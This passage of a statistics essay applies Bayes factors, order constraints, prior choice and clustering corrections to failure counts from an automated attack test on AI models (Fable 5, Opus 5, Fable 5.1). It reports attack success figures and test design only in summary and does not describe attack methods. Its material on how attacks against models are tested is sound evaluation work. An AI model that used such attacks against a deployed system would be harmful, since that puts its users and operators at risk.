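The second factor increases the support for the hypothesis because it specifies an order. P₀ is the probability of that order under what Mulder and colleagues call the completed prior, the prior the tester would use if the hypothesis included the equality but not the order. If θ₁ and ψ each have a Beta(1, 99) prior, θ₁ is larger half the time, so P₀ is 1/2 and this factor is 2.

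The third factor, E, is the average of the weight w times the indicator 1(θ₁ > ψ) over the unconstrained posterior, given that δ is zero. The weight is the completed prior divided by the prior that the unconstrained model implies for θ₁ and ψ when δ is zero, and it serves the same purpose as Verdinelli and Wasserman's correction for two versions. The indicator equals one when the order holds and zero otherwise. Fable 5 has the higher failure rate in nearly every posterior sample, so the indicator has little effect here and the average is about 0.58, as it was for the pair.

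Multiplying the three factors gives about 5.5. The formula works because it combines two comparisons that share a model, the one with the equality but no ordering. The corrected density ratio compares that model against the unconstrained model, and the counting method compares the model with both the equality and the ordering against it.

Mulder and colleagues also give a simpler version for testers who accept the implied prior:

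B = [π₁(δ = 0 | y) / π₁(δ = 0)] × [P₁(θ₁ > ψ | y, δ = 0) / P₁(θ₁ > ψ | δ = 0)],

where P₁ is a probability in the unconstrained model. This form appeared earlier in Mulder and Gelissen (2018), *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association*. The implied prior for the shared rate is Beta(1, 197), which puts ψ below θ₁ two thirds of the time even before the test. The second factor is therefore only about 1.5, but the first is the uncorrected 4.78, and the product is 7.2. On the log-odds scale the same simple formula gives about 3.0.

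Mulder and colleagues met the same distortion in a medical example, when they tested whether two kinds of immune cell in 36 HIV-positive newborns showed equal and positive standardized changes. Under their unconstrained prior, they expected effects of about 0.5. The simple formula would have implied a common effect of about 0.25, but they saw no reason why effects should be smaller if they were equal. The full formula gave a Bayes factor of 4.8.

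The hypothesis of a fall at every step has a Bayes factor of 5.1. The single-fall hypothesis is ahead of it by 1.4 to 1 with the simple formula on failure rates and by 1.07 to 1 with a Beta(1, 99) prior for the shared rate, but behind by 1.7 to 1 with the simple formula on log-odds. All three ratios are "barely worth mentioning", so the data don't distinguish between the two hypotheses. They do favor the unconstrained model over no change across all three versions by a factor of about 10²³.

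### How much of the result the first fall supplies

A Bayes factor of 5.1 for steady improvement, though close to its ceiling, provides very little evidence that Fable 5.1 improved on Opus 5.

The order θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ requires two things. First, Fable 5 must have the highest failure rate of the three. This had a prior probability of 1/3 and is now practically certain, which multiplies the Bayes factor by 3. Second, Fable 5.1 must have a lower failure rate than Opus 5. The probability of this rose from 1/2 to 0.856, which multiplies the Bayes factor by only 1.7. The Bayes factor would still have been 3 without any data on the step from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1.

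The table shows how the result would change if the seven failures were split differently between the last two models, with Fable 5 still at 70. The second row is the actual result.

| Failures of Opus 5 | Failures of Fable 5.1 | Fall at every step, against unconstrained | Fall at every step, against all other orders | One fall then no change, against unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 5.98 | about 1,300 | 0.26 |
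| 5 | 2 | 5.1 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 5.5 |

In the fourth row, the newest model failed more often than its predecessor, but the Bayes factor of 2.2 still favors a fall at every step. The rise from three failures to four is weak evidence against a fall at the last step, and the large first fall outweighs it. A reader who saw only the Bayes factor could not tell that the latest count had risen.

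This also happens with real data. Heck and Davis-Stober reanalysed a study of whether patients took more tablets than their doctor had prescribed. The hypothesis was that overconsumption falls as the number of daily doses rises. It occurred in 16 of 40 patients on one dose a day (40%), 4 of 36 on two (11%) and 2 of 15 on three (13%). The rate rises slightly between two and three doses, but with uniform priors the Bayes factor for a fall at every step is 2.11. Heck and Davis-Stober reasonably call this "only anecdotal evidence", but it still favours the ordering, and all of that support comes from the first step.

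The last column of the table is a useful check because it compares the single-fall hypothesis with a fall at every step. The first fall counts fully in favor of both, so this comparison removes most of what they have in common. If the newest version had failed four times against three, the single fall would have been favored by about 4 to 1.

### Choosing what to compare the order with

The table's two columns for a fall at every step use the same data and priors, and their numbers differ by a factor of up to 200 only because the rival hypotheses differ. When the rival is all other orders, which statisticians call the complement, the Bayes factor is the posterior odds of the ordering divided by its prior odds. For the Claude series, the posterior odds are 0.856 / 0.144, or 5.9, and the prior odds are 1 to 5, so the Bayes factor is about 30.

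This Bayes factor has no upper limit because the complement, unlike the unconstrained model, excludes the ordering and can therefore fit the data arbitrarily badly. It also reaches the upper end of "strong" on Jeffreys's scale, so a developer looking for an impressive figure would pick it. But the complement consists of five orders, and the data have ruled out the four in which Fable 5 is not the worst model. Those four only dilute the fifth, θ₁ > θ₃ > θ₂, in which the failure rate falls and then rises. Against that order alone, the Bayes factor for a fall at every step is 5.9. The other factor of five comes from including four orders that nobody who had seen the counts would defend.

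The breakfast cereal example of Klugkist and colleagues has a similar weakness. Nineteen shops each sold cereal in one of four package designs, and the analysis compared three theories about which designs sell best. The theory that sales rise from design 1 to design 4 had a posterior probability of 97% to 98%, and raising the prior variance from 11.8 to 1,000 barely changed this. But design 1 sold 14.6 boxes on average and design 2 only 13.4. An order with those two designs swapped would have matched the averages better, but it was not among the three theories. The winning theory was right about designs 3 and 4, which its rivals got badly wrong.

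Mulder's paper addresses a further difficulty with posterior probabilities. Software usually gives each listed hypothesis the same prior probability, so the posterior probabilities depend on how the analyst has divided up the possibilities. Mulder cites a 2005 example by Stern in which the probability of one ordering of four averages fell from 0.80 to 0.31 as more orderings were added to the list.

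In the Claude series, a specific hypothesis can get a higher posterior probability than a broader one that contains it when two analysts compare different sets of hypotheses. One analyst gives equal prior probabilities to the single fall, the fall at every step and all other orders, and gets posterior probabilities of 51%, 47% and 2%. A second analyst compares only the single fall with the unconstrained model and gets 85% and 15%. The unconstrained model gets only 15% even though it includes the fall at every step, along with every other order. Mulder finds the same pattern in a study of perceived discrimination, where a specific ordering of two effects received 12% and the broader hypothesis that the effects were not both zero received 3%. Mulder likens this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that it implies.

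Mulder's remedy is to derive the prior probabilities of all the hypotheses from one prior distribution. The analyst first decides how probable each equality is, then gives each ordering the share it occupies in the prior. Suppose the analyst gives "θ₂ = θ₃" and "all three rates differ" the same prior probability, as Mulder's default rule does when the candidate equalities are θ₁ = θ₂ and θ₂ = θ₃. The single fall then has a posterior probability of 73%, the same as no change had when Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were compared alone, and a fall at every step has 23%. The two 73% figures should match, because Fable 5's results carry no information about which of the two later models is safer. Mulder acknowledges the drawback that committing to an order no longer raises a hypothesis's posterior probability relative to no change, and therefore recommends reporting the prior probabilities, the posterior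 probabilities and the Bayes factors together. This seems the best option for a developer's announcement, since a developer can make any one of these figures look better through a choice that readers don't see.

### One joint test or a test of each step

A developer can also test each step separately. The evidence for a fall at the first step, from Fable 5 to Opus 5, is conclusive. The Bayes factor for a fall is at its maximum of 2 against the unconstrained model and far above a trillion against a rise. At the second step, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the Bayes factor for a fall is 1.7 against the unconstrained model and 5.9 against a rise, but the Bayes factor for no change against a fall is about 1.6.

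The separate Bayes factors, 2 and 1.7, can't be multiplied to give the joint value of 5.1, because Opus 5 is in both comparisons. If Opus 5 has a lower failure rate than Fable 5, its rate is probably fairly low, so the prior chance that the next model's rate is lower still is 1/3 instead of 1/2. Evidence for a second fall therefore counts for more in the joint test than in a separate one.

The joint test is also more favorable to the latest model. It puts a fall at every step almost level with one fall and then no change (1.07 to 1), whereas the test of the last step alone favors no change by 1.6 to 1. Both tests use the same data on that step. But a fall at every step predicts that Fable 5 is the worst of three separate failure rates, which gains it a factor of 3, while the single-fall hypothesis predicts only that it is the worse of two, which gains it a factor of 2. Some credit for the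 first fall is therefore counted in what looks like a comparison about the second.

Which test is appropriate depends on the claim.

| Claim | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Against unconstrained | Against its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is safer than the one before | 1/6 | 0.86 | 5.1 | 30 |
| Fable 5.1 is the safest of the three | 1/3 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5 | 1/2 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
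| Fable 5.1 is safer than Fable 5 | 1/2 | nearly 1 | 2.0 | over a trillion |

The first three claims have the same posterior probability because they all depend on one uncertain comparison, Opus 5 against Fable 5.1. Their Bayes factors differ only because their prior probabilities differ. A customer deciding whether to replace Opus 5 with Fable 5.1 needs the third row, and ideally also the comparison with no change. The first row suits someone who wants to know whether each of a developer's releases improved on the one before. A customer who still uses Fable 5 needs only the fourth row and, judging by this attack test alone, can upgrade with confidence.

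### Sampling rare orders, and the software

For three versions, it is enough to count the posterior samples that follow the order. With 100,000 samples, the Bayes factor of 5.1 has a simulation error of about 0.007. The Bayes factor of 30 against all other orders has a larger error, about 0.3, because it depends on the small share of samples that break the order. Heck and Davis-Stober recommend reporting this error, which they calculate by treating the number of samples that follow the order as a binomial count. The error measures only the precision of the computation, so drawing more samples would reduce it but would not make up for having only seven failures.

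Counting samples becomes impractical when the order is rare. With ten versions, one prior sample in 3,628,800 obeys a given order, so a run of 100,000 would most likely contain none. If the versions have a common prior, the tester doesn't need to count prior samples, because the share that obeys the order is exactly 1/10!. The tester still has to estimate the posterior share, which may be tiny if the data contradict the order.

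Heck and Davis-Stober adapt a stepwise method for this problem, in which the tester imposes the constraints a few at a time. The tester first estimates the share of all samples with θ₁ > θ₂, then the share with θ₂ > θ₃ among samples that already satisfy the first constraint, and so on. The product of these shares is the share of samples that satisfy the whole order. In the prior for ten versions, the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/10, none of which is hard to estimate. From the second stage on, the samples must come from a distribution restricted to the earlier constraints. A Gibbs sampler can draw them by updating one failure rate at a time, within the limits set by the others. An automatic version keeps sampling at each stage until a set minimum number of samples satisfy the constraints, so that no share is estimated as zero.

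Splitting up the list of constraints doesn't help when a single constraint is almost never met. For example, testing whether the Claude models got worse at every step requires the share of posterior samples in which Opus 5 has a higher failure rate than Fable 5. Fewer than one sample in a trillion meets that constraint, so numerical integration is a better way to calculate the share.

Several free packages for the statistical language R do these calculations. Heck and Davis-Stober's multinomineq is the most natural choice for failure counts. The user enters the number of failures, the number of attempts and the order constraints, and gets Bayes factors against both the unconstrained model and the complement, with their simulation errors. The package uses a uniform prior on every rate by default, so reproducing the figures above requires changing the prior to Beta(1, 99). The methods in their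 paper do not cover exact equalities, so they can test the single-fall hypothesis only as a near-equality.

BFpack and bain accept hypotheses that combine equalities and orderings, typed much as they would be written on paper. By default, both give the listed hypotheses equal prior probabilities and define the complement within the unconstrained model. BFpack's adjusted fractional Bayes factor builds a prior from the data, so it would not reproduce the Beta(1, 99) results. bain approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, which is risky with only two failures.

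Testers who need a custom statistical model can follow *A tutorial on generalizing the default Bayesian t-test* (Faulkenberry, 2018). It uses posterior samples from one fitted model to test exact values with the Savage-Dickey ratio, and to test directions and intervals by counting samples. For three failure counts with beta priors, though, a tester can draw and count the samples in about ten lines of code and see exactly which prior and rival hypothesis produced the Bayes factor.

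## How the prior decides the result when failures are rare

The figures so far use a Beta(1, 99) prior. A tester could instead use a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such a prior reasonable when detailed knowledge is lacking. In 2,800 attempts each, Opus 5 failed five times and Fable 5.1 failed twice. For these same results, switching to uniform priors raises the plain Savage-Dickey ratio from 4.8 to about 230, and the version corrected for the shared rate from 2.8 to about 230. On Jeffreys's scale, the corrected ratio moves from "barely worth mentioning" to "decisive".

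Changing the prior affects the comparison between the two hypotheses about the whole series just as much. With Beta(1, 99) priors, the Bayes factor favored one fall in the failure rate followed by no change over a fall at every step by at most 1.4 to 1. With uniform priors, it favors the single fall by about 90 to 1.

### Where the factor of 230 comes from

Suppose the tester has seen Opus 5's five failures and must predict Fable 5.1's count. If nothing has changed, both AI models share a failure rate that is probably around 0.2%, and the chance of exactly two failures is about 8.2%. In the unconstrained model with independent uniform priors, Opus 5's result gives no information about Fable 5.1. Every count from 0 to 2,800 is equally likely, so the chance of exactly two failures is 1 in 2,801, or 0.036%. Dividing 8.2% by 0.036% gives a Bayes factor of about 230 in favor of no change.

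With Beta(1, 99) priors, the same two probabilities are 8.8% and 3.2%, and their ratio is 2.8. The no-change prediction is almost unchanged. The unconstrained model predicts far worse with uniform priors because it puts nearly all its probability on results that nobody expects. Under those priors, Fable 5.1 has a 97.5% chance of a failure rate above 2.5%, the observed rate of the worst AI model in the series, and a 50% chance of failing more than half the time.

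A prior centered on 50% poorly describes what a developer expects from a new flagship model, although high failure rates do occur. Anthropic reports that, in a related test, an attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 19% of its computer-use attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Uniform priors can also hide a drop in safety. Suppose the old version never failed and the new one failed seven times. The Bayes factor favors a change by 7.7 with Beta(1, 99) priors, but with uniform priors it favors no change by about 11, which counts as "strong" evidence. With uniform priors, the new version would need 11 failures against none before the Bayes factor favored a change. Two equally safe models would produce a split that uneven only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

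### The Lindley-Bartlett effect

Statisticians have known the general problem since 1957, when Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett each wrote about it. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, give the Bayes factor for a simple case, in which the estimate and the prior both follow bell curves. (An A/B test compares two variants of something, such as a web page, on separate groups of users.) Let the estimated difference be z standard errors from zero, and let the prior for the true difference be centered on zero with a standard deviation of w standard errors. Their formula, turned over to give the factor for no change, is

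B₀₁ = √(1 + w²) × exp[−(z²/2) × w²/(1 + w²)].

As the prior gets wider, the exponential term approaches exp(−z²/2), but the square root keeps growing in proportion to w. For a difference of two standard errors, which is barely significant in a conventional test, B₀₁ is 0.52 when w is 3, which slightly favors a change. It rises to 1.4 when w is 10, 13.5 when w is 100 and 135 when w is 1,000. A tester can therefore get any amount of support for no change by widening the prior.

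w becomes large when the prior is wider, as in Bartlett's version, or when a larger sample shrinks the standard error while the prior stays fixed, as in Lindley's. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) describes the result of the larger sample as an extra factor of √n in favor of the null hypothesis. Lindley's version is easier to defend than Bartlett's, because a difference that stays at two standard errors as the sample grows is becoming very small. In Bartlett's version, the extra support for the null comes only from the tester's vagueness.

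A flat prior over an unlimited range leaves the Bayes factor undefined, though it doesn't cause this problem for estimation. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) points out that as a bell-curve prior gets wider, its posterior approaches the one from a flat prior, but its Bayes factor degenerates.

A failure rate can't go below 0 or above 100%, so a uniform prior on it is a proper distribution and the Bayes factor exists. This is partly why Wagenmakers and colleagues, who warn about vague priors elsewhere, were comfortable with uniform priors on rates. But the prior's influence depends on its width relative to the standard error, which is about 0.09 percentage points for the two Claude models. Two independent uniform priors give the difference a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, or about 430 standard errors. Beta(1, 99) priors reduce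 that to 1.4 points, or about 15 standard errors.

The change in the Savage-Dickey ratio comes almost entirely from the prior density at zero, which drops from 49.75 to 1 when we switch from Beta(1, 99) to uniform priors. The posterior density at zero changes only from 238 to 230.

### Results for a range of priors

In a Beta(1, b) prior, a larger b means the tester expects safer models, and b = 1 gives the uniform prior. In the corrected column below, the failure rate that both versions share under the no-change hypothesis has the same Beta(1, b) prior as each version's own rate.

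| Prior on each rate | Mean failure rate | Plain ratio | Corrected B₀₁ | Probability that Fable 5.1 is safer, if the rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 230 | 230 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 48 | 26 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 9.4 | 5.1 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 399) | 0.25% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| Beta(1, 799) | 0.125% | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

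For small b, the corrected B₀₁ is roughly 230 divided by b. It reaches its minimum of 0.95 at about b = 799, where the prior mean equals the two models' observed failure rate. So even a tester who saw the results and then chose the prior in this family that most favors a change would have no real evidence of one. Depending on b, the same results can give a Bayes factor anywhere from 0.95, which is no real evidence either way, to 230, which is decisive evidence of no change.

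The last column stays the same because both versions have the same prior, and scaling that prior favors neither. The Bayes factor for a fall at every step depends on such probabilities, so it also stays the same, at 5.1 against the unconstrained model.

More testing would not make the equality results agree. With ten times as many attempts and failures, the corrected Bayes factors from the first and fourth rows would still differ by a factor of more than 80.

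### Putting the prior on the log odds ratio

In 1998 the statistician J. Howard used an example about infected cattle to show an odd consequence of independent priors on two rates. Suppose somebody has independent uniform priors for the rates at which English and Scottish cows carry a virus, then learns that the English rate is 80%. That person must now believe with 80% probability that the English rate is higher. By the same reasoning, a tester who learned that Opus 5's failure rate was exactly 0.18% would, absurdly, have to be 99.8% sure that the next model would be worse before running any tests on it. With independent Beta(1, 99) priors, the figure is still 84%.

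An alternative, published by Kass and Vaidyanathan in 1992, works on the log-odds scale. Write μ for the average of the two versions' log-odds and λ for the difference between them, which is called the log odds ratio:

log-odds of θ₂ = μ + λ/2,

log-odds of θ₃ = μ − λ/2.

The no-change hypothesis is λ = 0. The tester gives μ and λ independent normal priors, so learning one version's failure rate moves the expected rate for the other towards it. Because the priors are independent, the Savage-Dickey ratio needs no correction. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) presents the R package abtest, which implements this test.

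The prior on μ can be vague without much harm, because both hypotheses use it and its width largely cancels. If this prior is nearly flat over the relevant range, the test depends mainly on how the seven failures split between the models. The prior on λ still matters, though much less than the choice of b did above.

| Standard deviation of λ | 95% of prior changes in the odds of failure are within a factor of | B₀₁ | Probability that Fable 5.1 is safer, if the rates differ |
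|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.45 | 0.87 |

All three Bayes factors are close to 1, so five failures against two are almost no evidence either way. The prior now slightly changes the probability that Fable 5.1 is safer, because a tester who expects only small changes needs more than seven failures to be confident of a change's direction.

The default priors in abtest, which have a standard deviation of 1 for both μ and λ, give a Bayes factor of about 1.6. They center μ on a failure rate of 50%, nearly seven standard deviations from the rates observed in the two models. A wider prior on μ, centered on a lower failure rate, would suit tests of rare failures better.

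*A Puzzle of Proportions* compares the two approaches on 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The median Bayes factor for no difference was 12.30 with independent uniform priors and 4.79 with abtest's defaults. The gap was widest where events were rare. In a comparison of two human papillomavirus vaccines, the Bayes factors for equal efficacy were around 100 for several outcomes with the uniform priors, but never more than 10 with abtest's defaults.

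The two methods can support opposite conclusions. In a large trial of aspirin, which resembles a safety test with rare failures, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. Independent uniform priors give a Bayes factor of about 20 in favor of no effect, while the log-odds method gives 5.4 in favor of an effect. Doctors using the first method would have concluded that aspirin probably had no effect, even though the observed rate of fatal heart attacks was less than half as high in the aspirin group.

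In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two groups of 100 have no events, and the Bayes factor for equal rates is 50.75 with uniform priors and 1.40 with a prior on the log-odds scale. If each group has 50 events, the Bayes factors are 5.70 and 3.67. The paper attributes the difference to the log-odds transformation. The independence of the uniform priors does not explain it, since a test with dependent priors placed directly on the rates showed the same pattern. If one rate is zero, the expected gap under a uniform prior on the other is 50 percentage points, so a small observed gap counts as evidence that the rates are equal. On the log-odds scale, the prior describes proportional changes, so the expected gap shrinks as the rates approach zero.

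The paper's recommendation to use the log-odds method by default is convincing for safety tests, because developers and their critics already talk about halving a failure rate. Few of them would expect a rate below 1% to change by 50 percentage points.

### Setting a prior before the scores are seen

Earlier versions are a natural basis for the prior. Before Opus 5, Fable 5 had failed this test 2.50% of the time and Sonnet 5 2.25%. A Beta(1, 41) prior has a similar mean, about 2.4%, and gives a corrected B₀₁ of 6.0. But two models are too few to show how far from the mean a model might fall. The spread of the Beta(1, 99) prior is also questionable, because it puts the chance of a failure rate above 19%, the rate Haiku 4.5 showed on the related test, at about one in a billion. A normal prior on the log-odds scale can treat such high rates as unlikely without making them almost impossible.

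Companies that run many A/B tests can fit a prior to their past results. Schultzberg and Frånberg say this takes at least 200 results per program, and warn that calibration still fails if the record mixes measures with very different effects or includes only successful tests. An AI developer would have to pool many safety tests to reach 200, which risks mixing such measures, and published results may leave out the unsuccessful tests.

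For testers without a record of past tests, Schultzberg and Frånberg suggest a heavy-tailed prior whose width equals the smallest effect the test is meant to detect. If the smallest change a developer cares about is a halving or doubling of the odds of failure, a comparable normal prior on λ has a standard deviation of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. With that prior, B₀₁ for the two Claude models is almost exactly 1.

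In *Prior sensitivity of null hypothesis Bayesian testing*, Hoijtink (2022) shows that recommended default prior widths usually bias the test for or against the null hypothesis. Hoijtink proposes choosing the width so that the Bayes factor is 19 in favor of no difference when the observed difference is zero, which gives the test known error properties. But this rule was designed for normally distributed data, and it requires an implausibly wide prior when there are only seven failures. For the Bayes factor to reach 19 with an even split, the prior on λ would need a standard deviation of about 15, which implies a one-in-three chance that the odds of failure had changed more than a millionfold.

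A tester can also ask experts for a median and a plausible range, and fit the prior to their answers. Gronau and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that is considering stress training for new staff. The company selling the training predicts that it will raise the share of recruits who stay for six months by 15 percentage points, with a 95% range of 2.5 to 27.5. In the trial, 269 of 500 trained recruits stay, compared with 249 of 500 untrained recruits, a rise of 4 points. The Bayes factor favors no effect over the company's prediction by a factor of about 7. The training may still help a little, but the company predicted too large an effect. An AI developer who promised a tenfold improvement and delivered a modest one would get the same result.

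Whatever its source, a prior should be checked against the data it predicts. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that a prior's influence can't be judged without the model of the measurements. In a prior predictive check, the tester draws failure rates from the prior, simulates failure counts from those rates and asks whether the counts look realistic. A uniform prior fails this check because it predicts an average of 1,400 failures in 2,800 attempts, with a 0.2% probability of five or fewer. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the average is 28 and the probability of five or fewer is 19%.

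The tester should do all this before seeing the scores, and ideally publish the prior with a date. Otherwise, a developer whose new model did slightly worse could pick a wide prior afterwards and announce strong evidence that safety had not changed. Tendeiro (2019) warns in *My Current Views Over the Bayes Factor* that such "B-hacking" is entirely possible, just as researchers can hunt for a small p-value.

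Even when the prior is fixed in advance, some readers would have chosen another, so the report should show how the Bayes factor changes with the prior. Gronau and colleagues do this for a trial of progesterone, in which 74.7% of women on the hormone had a live birth, against 72.5% on a placebo. The default analysis favors no effect over a benefit by a factor of about 2, and the evidence stays weak for every combination of prior center and width they tried. *A Puzzle of Proportions* adds that varying the parameters within one family of priors can give false reassurance. In its examples with rare events, every setting tested for the independent priors still gave substantial support for no difference, and only switching to another family showed how fragile that support was.

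### The dispute over Bayes factors

Some statisticians conclude that Bayes factors are too sensitive to the prior to be the main result of a test. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (Yao and Gelman, 2020) lists the failure of Bayes factors under flat or weak priors among the basic defects of Bayesian statistics, and notes that avoiding such priors would go against most Bayesian practice. *A Review of Issues About Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* (Tendeiro and Kiers, 2019) collects 11 concerns. One of Tendeiro's examples is a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100. Across four beta priors, the Bayes factor for a biased coin ranges from 0.09, strong evidence that the coin is fair, to 1.55, slight evidence that it is biased.

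Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers replied in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2022) that several of these supposed flaws are strengths. They argue that a Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predicted the data, and a model's predictions depend on its prior, so the Bayes factor should depend on the prior too. The calculation for Fable 5.1 supports this view. The uniform prior predicted the two failures very poorly, and the Bayes factor of 230 accurately measures how poorly. It would be a mistake to read that number as evidence that the two AI models are equally safe.

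They also argue that the sensitivity is milder in practice than critics fear. *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by the two of them and de Ron, shows that removing the most extreme half of a common default prior for comparing averages can at most double the evidence for a difference. This is correct, but the same arithmetic gives a much larger effect when failures are rare. With uniform priors on two rates, only 2% of the prior probability lies on differences smaller than one percentage point. Removing the other 98% multiplies the evidence for a difference by 50, which lowers B₀₁ for the Claude pair from 230 to 4.6.

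The defence of Bayes factors is weakest on default priors. In *Different perspectives on the Bayes factor* (2021), Tendeiro quotes van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers as saying that a default Bayes factor, "however blindly applied", is usually better than none. This is doubtful for safety tests with rare failures. Anthropic's statement that counts of five and two failures are "not distinguishable from noise" is a better guide than a Bayes factor of 230 from a default prior.

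Tendeiro and Kiers prefer to emphasize the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses, but these also depend heavily on the prior. Starting from even odds, the probability of no change is 99.6% with uniform priors, 73% with Beta(1, 99) priors and 51% with a prior on λ that has a standard deviation of 1. Tendeiro also suggests estimating the size of the difference, which is less sensitive to the prior. The 95% posterior interval for Opus 5's failure rate minus Fable 5.1's runs from −0.09 to 0.32 percentage points with Beta(1, 99) priors and from −0.10 to 0.33 with uniform priors, even though switching between these priors changes the corrected Bayes factor by a factor of more than 80.

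A tester can compare this interval with a range of changes too small to matter. If differences of up to 0.25 points either way are negligible, the posterior probability of a negligible difference is about 92%. If the limit is 0.1 points, the probability is 48% with Beta(1, 99) priors and 47% with uniform ones. The tester needs to report these probabilities directly, because converting them into a Bayes factor makes the result sensitive to the prior again. The Bayes factor for a difference inside the 0.1-point range against one outside it is about 9 with Beta(1, 99) priors and about 440 with uniform ones.

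The main objection to intervals is that they assume a difference exists, so they can't show whether there is one. This objection is weaker for AI models than in some sciences, because two versions with different training are very unlikely to have exactly the same failure rate, and a developer who reports "no change" almost certainly means that any change is too small to matter.

The negligible range is itself a judgment, but people can argue about it in terms of consequences. Even a gap of 0.1 percentage points can matter. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed at least once 83% of the time at Opus 5's observed rate and 51% of the time at Fable 5.1's. A customer who expects persistent attackers would need a narrower range than one who expects a few opportunists, and 2,800 attempts per model are too few to show whether the difference falls within that narrower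 range.

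## Attempts, prompts and versions that are not independent

The Bayes factors so far treat the 2,800 attempts on each Claude model as independent. But the attack test made 200 attempts at each of only 14 test cases, and all three models were tested on the same 14. Repeated attempts at one case usually provide weaker evidence than independent attempts. Using the same cases for every version can strengthen the evidence. The models may also share training data or weights (the learned numbers that define a model), which would mainly affect the prior.

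### Repeated attempts at one test case

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that at least one attack succeeded in six of the 14 test cases for Fable 5, one for Opus 5 and two for Fable 5.1. So all five of Opus 5's failures came from a single case, while Fable 5.1's two failures came from different cases. Without that single case, Opus 5 would have had a perfect score and Fable 5.1 would have looked less safe than Opus 5.

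Statisticians measure this clustering with ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same case. It is 0 if every case has the same failure rate, and 1 if the model always fails in some cases and never in the others. The variance of the number of failures in m attempts at one case is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. This makes it larger than for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

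design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 200 and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. The 2,800 attempts therefore give as much information as 2,800 / 20.9, or about 134, independent attempts. This number is the effective sample size.

As a rough adjustment, we can divide both the failures and the attempts by 20.9 and repeat the earlier calculation with Beta(1, 99) priors. Fable 5 then has 3.3 failures in 134 attempts, and Opus 5 has 0.24 failures. The Bayes factor for a difference falls from about 60 trillion to 2.3 (the plain Savage-Dickey ratio, without the correction for the shared rate, gives 3.4). It falls this far partly because a Beta(1, 99) prior has the same weight as 98 attempts without a failure, almost as much as the adjusted data. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the Bayes factor for no change falls from 2.8 to 1.3. If their rates differ, the probability that Fable 5.1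 is safer falls from 86% to 54%.

A tester can roughly estimate the true ρ from the published counts by comparing how often two attempts at the same case both fail with how often two attempts at different cases do. For Opus 5 the estimate is 0.02, which gives a design effect of 5, so its five failures count as one. For Fable 5 the estimate depends on how its 70 failures were divided among its six cases, which Anthropic does not report. An even division gives a ρ of about 0.03, while 65 failures in one case and one in each of the others gives about 0.3. With a separate estimate for each model, the Bayes factor for a difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is about 80 for the even division and 2.3 for the uneven one. Estimates of ρ from 14 cases are very uncertain, but both Bayes factors are far below 60 trillion.

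The figure of 60 trillion still answers a narrower question, whether Opus 5 is safer than Fable 5 on these 14 cases. For that question, the differences between cases are not sampling error, and the attempts at each case are independent unless the attacker learns from one attempt to the next. Such learning is unlikely, because in a companion test on coding, Gray Swan trains the attacker beforehand and runs it unchanged. Opus 5 is therefore almost certainly safer than Fable 5 on these cases. The adjustment matters when somebody treats the 14 cases as a sample of computer-use attacks in general, as most readers of a safety announcement will. The blog Future Ethics reports that NIST, the US standards agency, criticizes AI evaluations in its publication AI 800-3 for confusing these two questions.

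More attempts at the same cases can't solve the problem. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of cases divided by ρ, which here is 14 / 0.1, or 140. Ten attempts per case would have given an effective sample size of 74, so the other 190 added only 60. Anthropic ran its automated behavioral audit of Opus 5 on about 1,600 scenario descriptions, twice each. With the same ρ, those 3,200 sessions would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

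Testers can still choose how to divide a fixed number of attempts among the cases. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own beta distribution, update it after every attempt, and choose the next prompt by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the whole set. On two tests of AI agents, their method needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts to estimate how many prompts exceed a chosen success rate. It gained little on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way. It may also gain little on the Claude attack test, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 never failed in most of the cases. Kher and colleagues also treat the prompts as unrelated, so their method improves the estimates for those prompts but doesn't show how the model would do on new ones.

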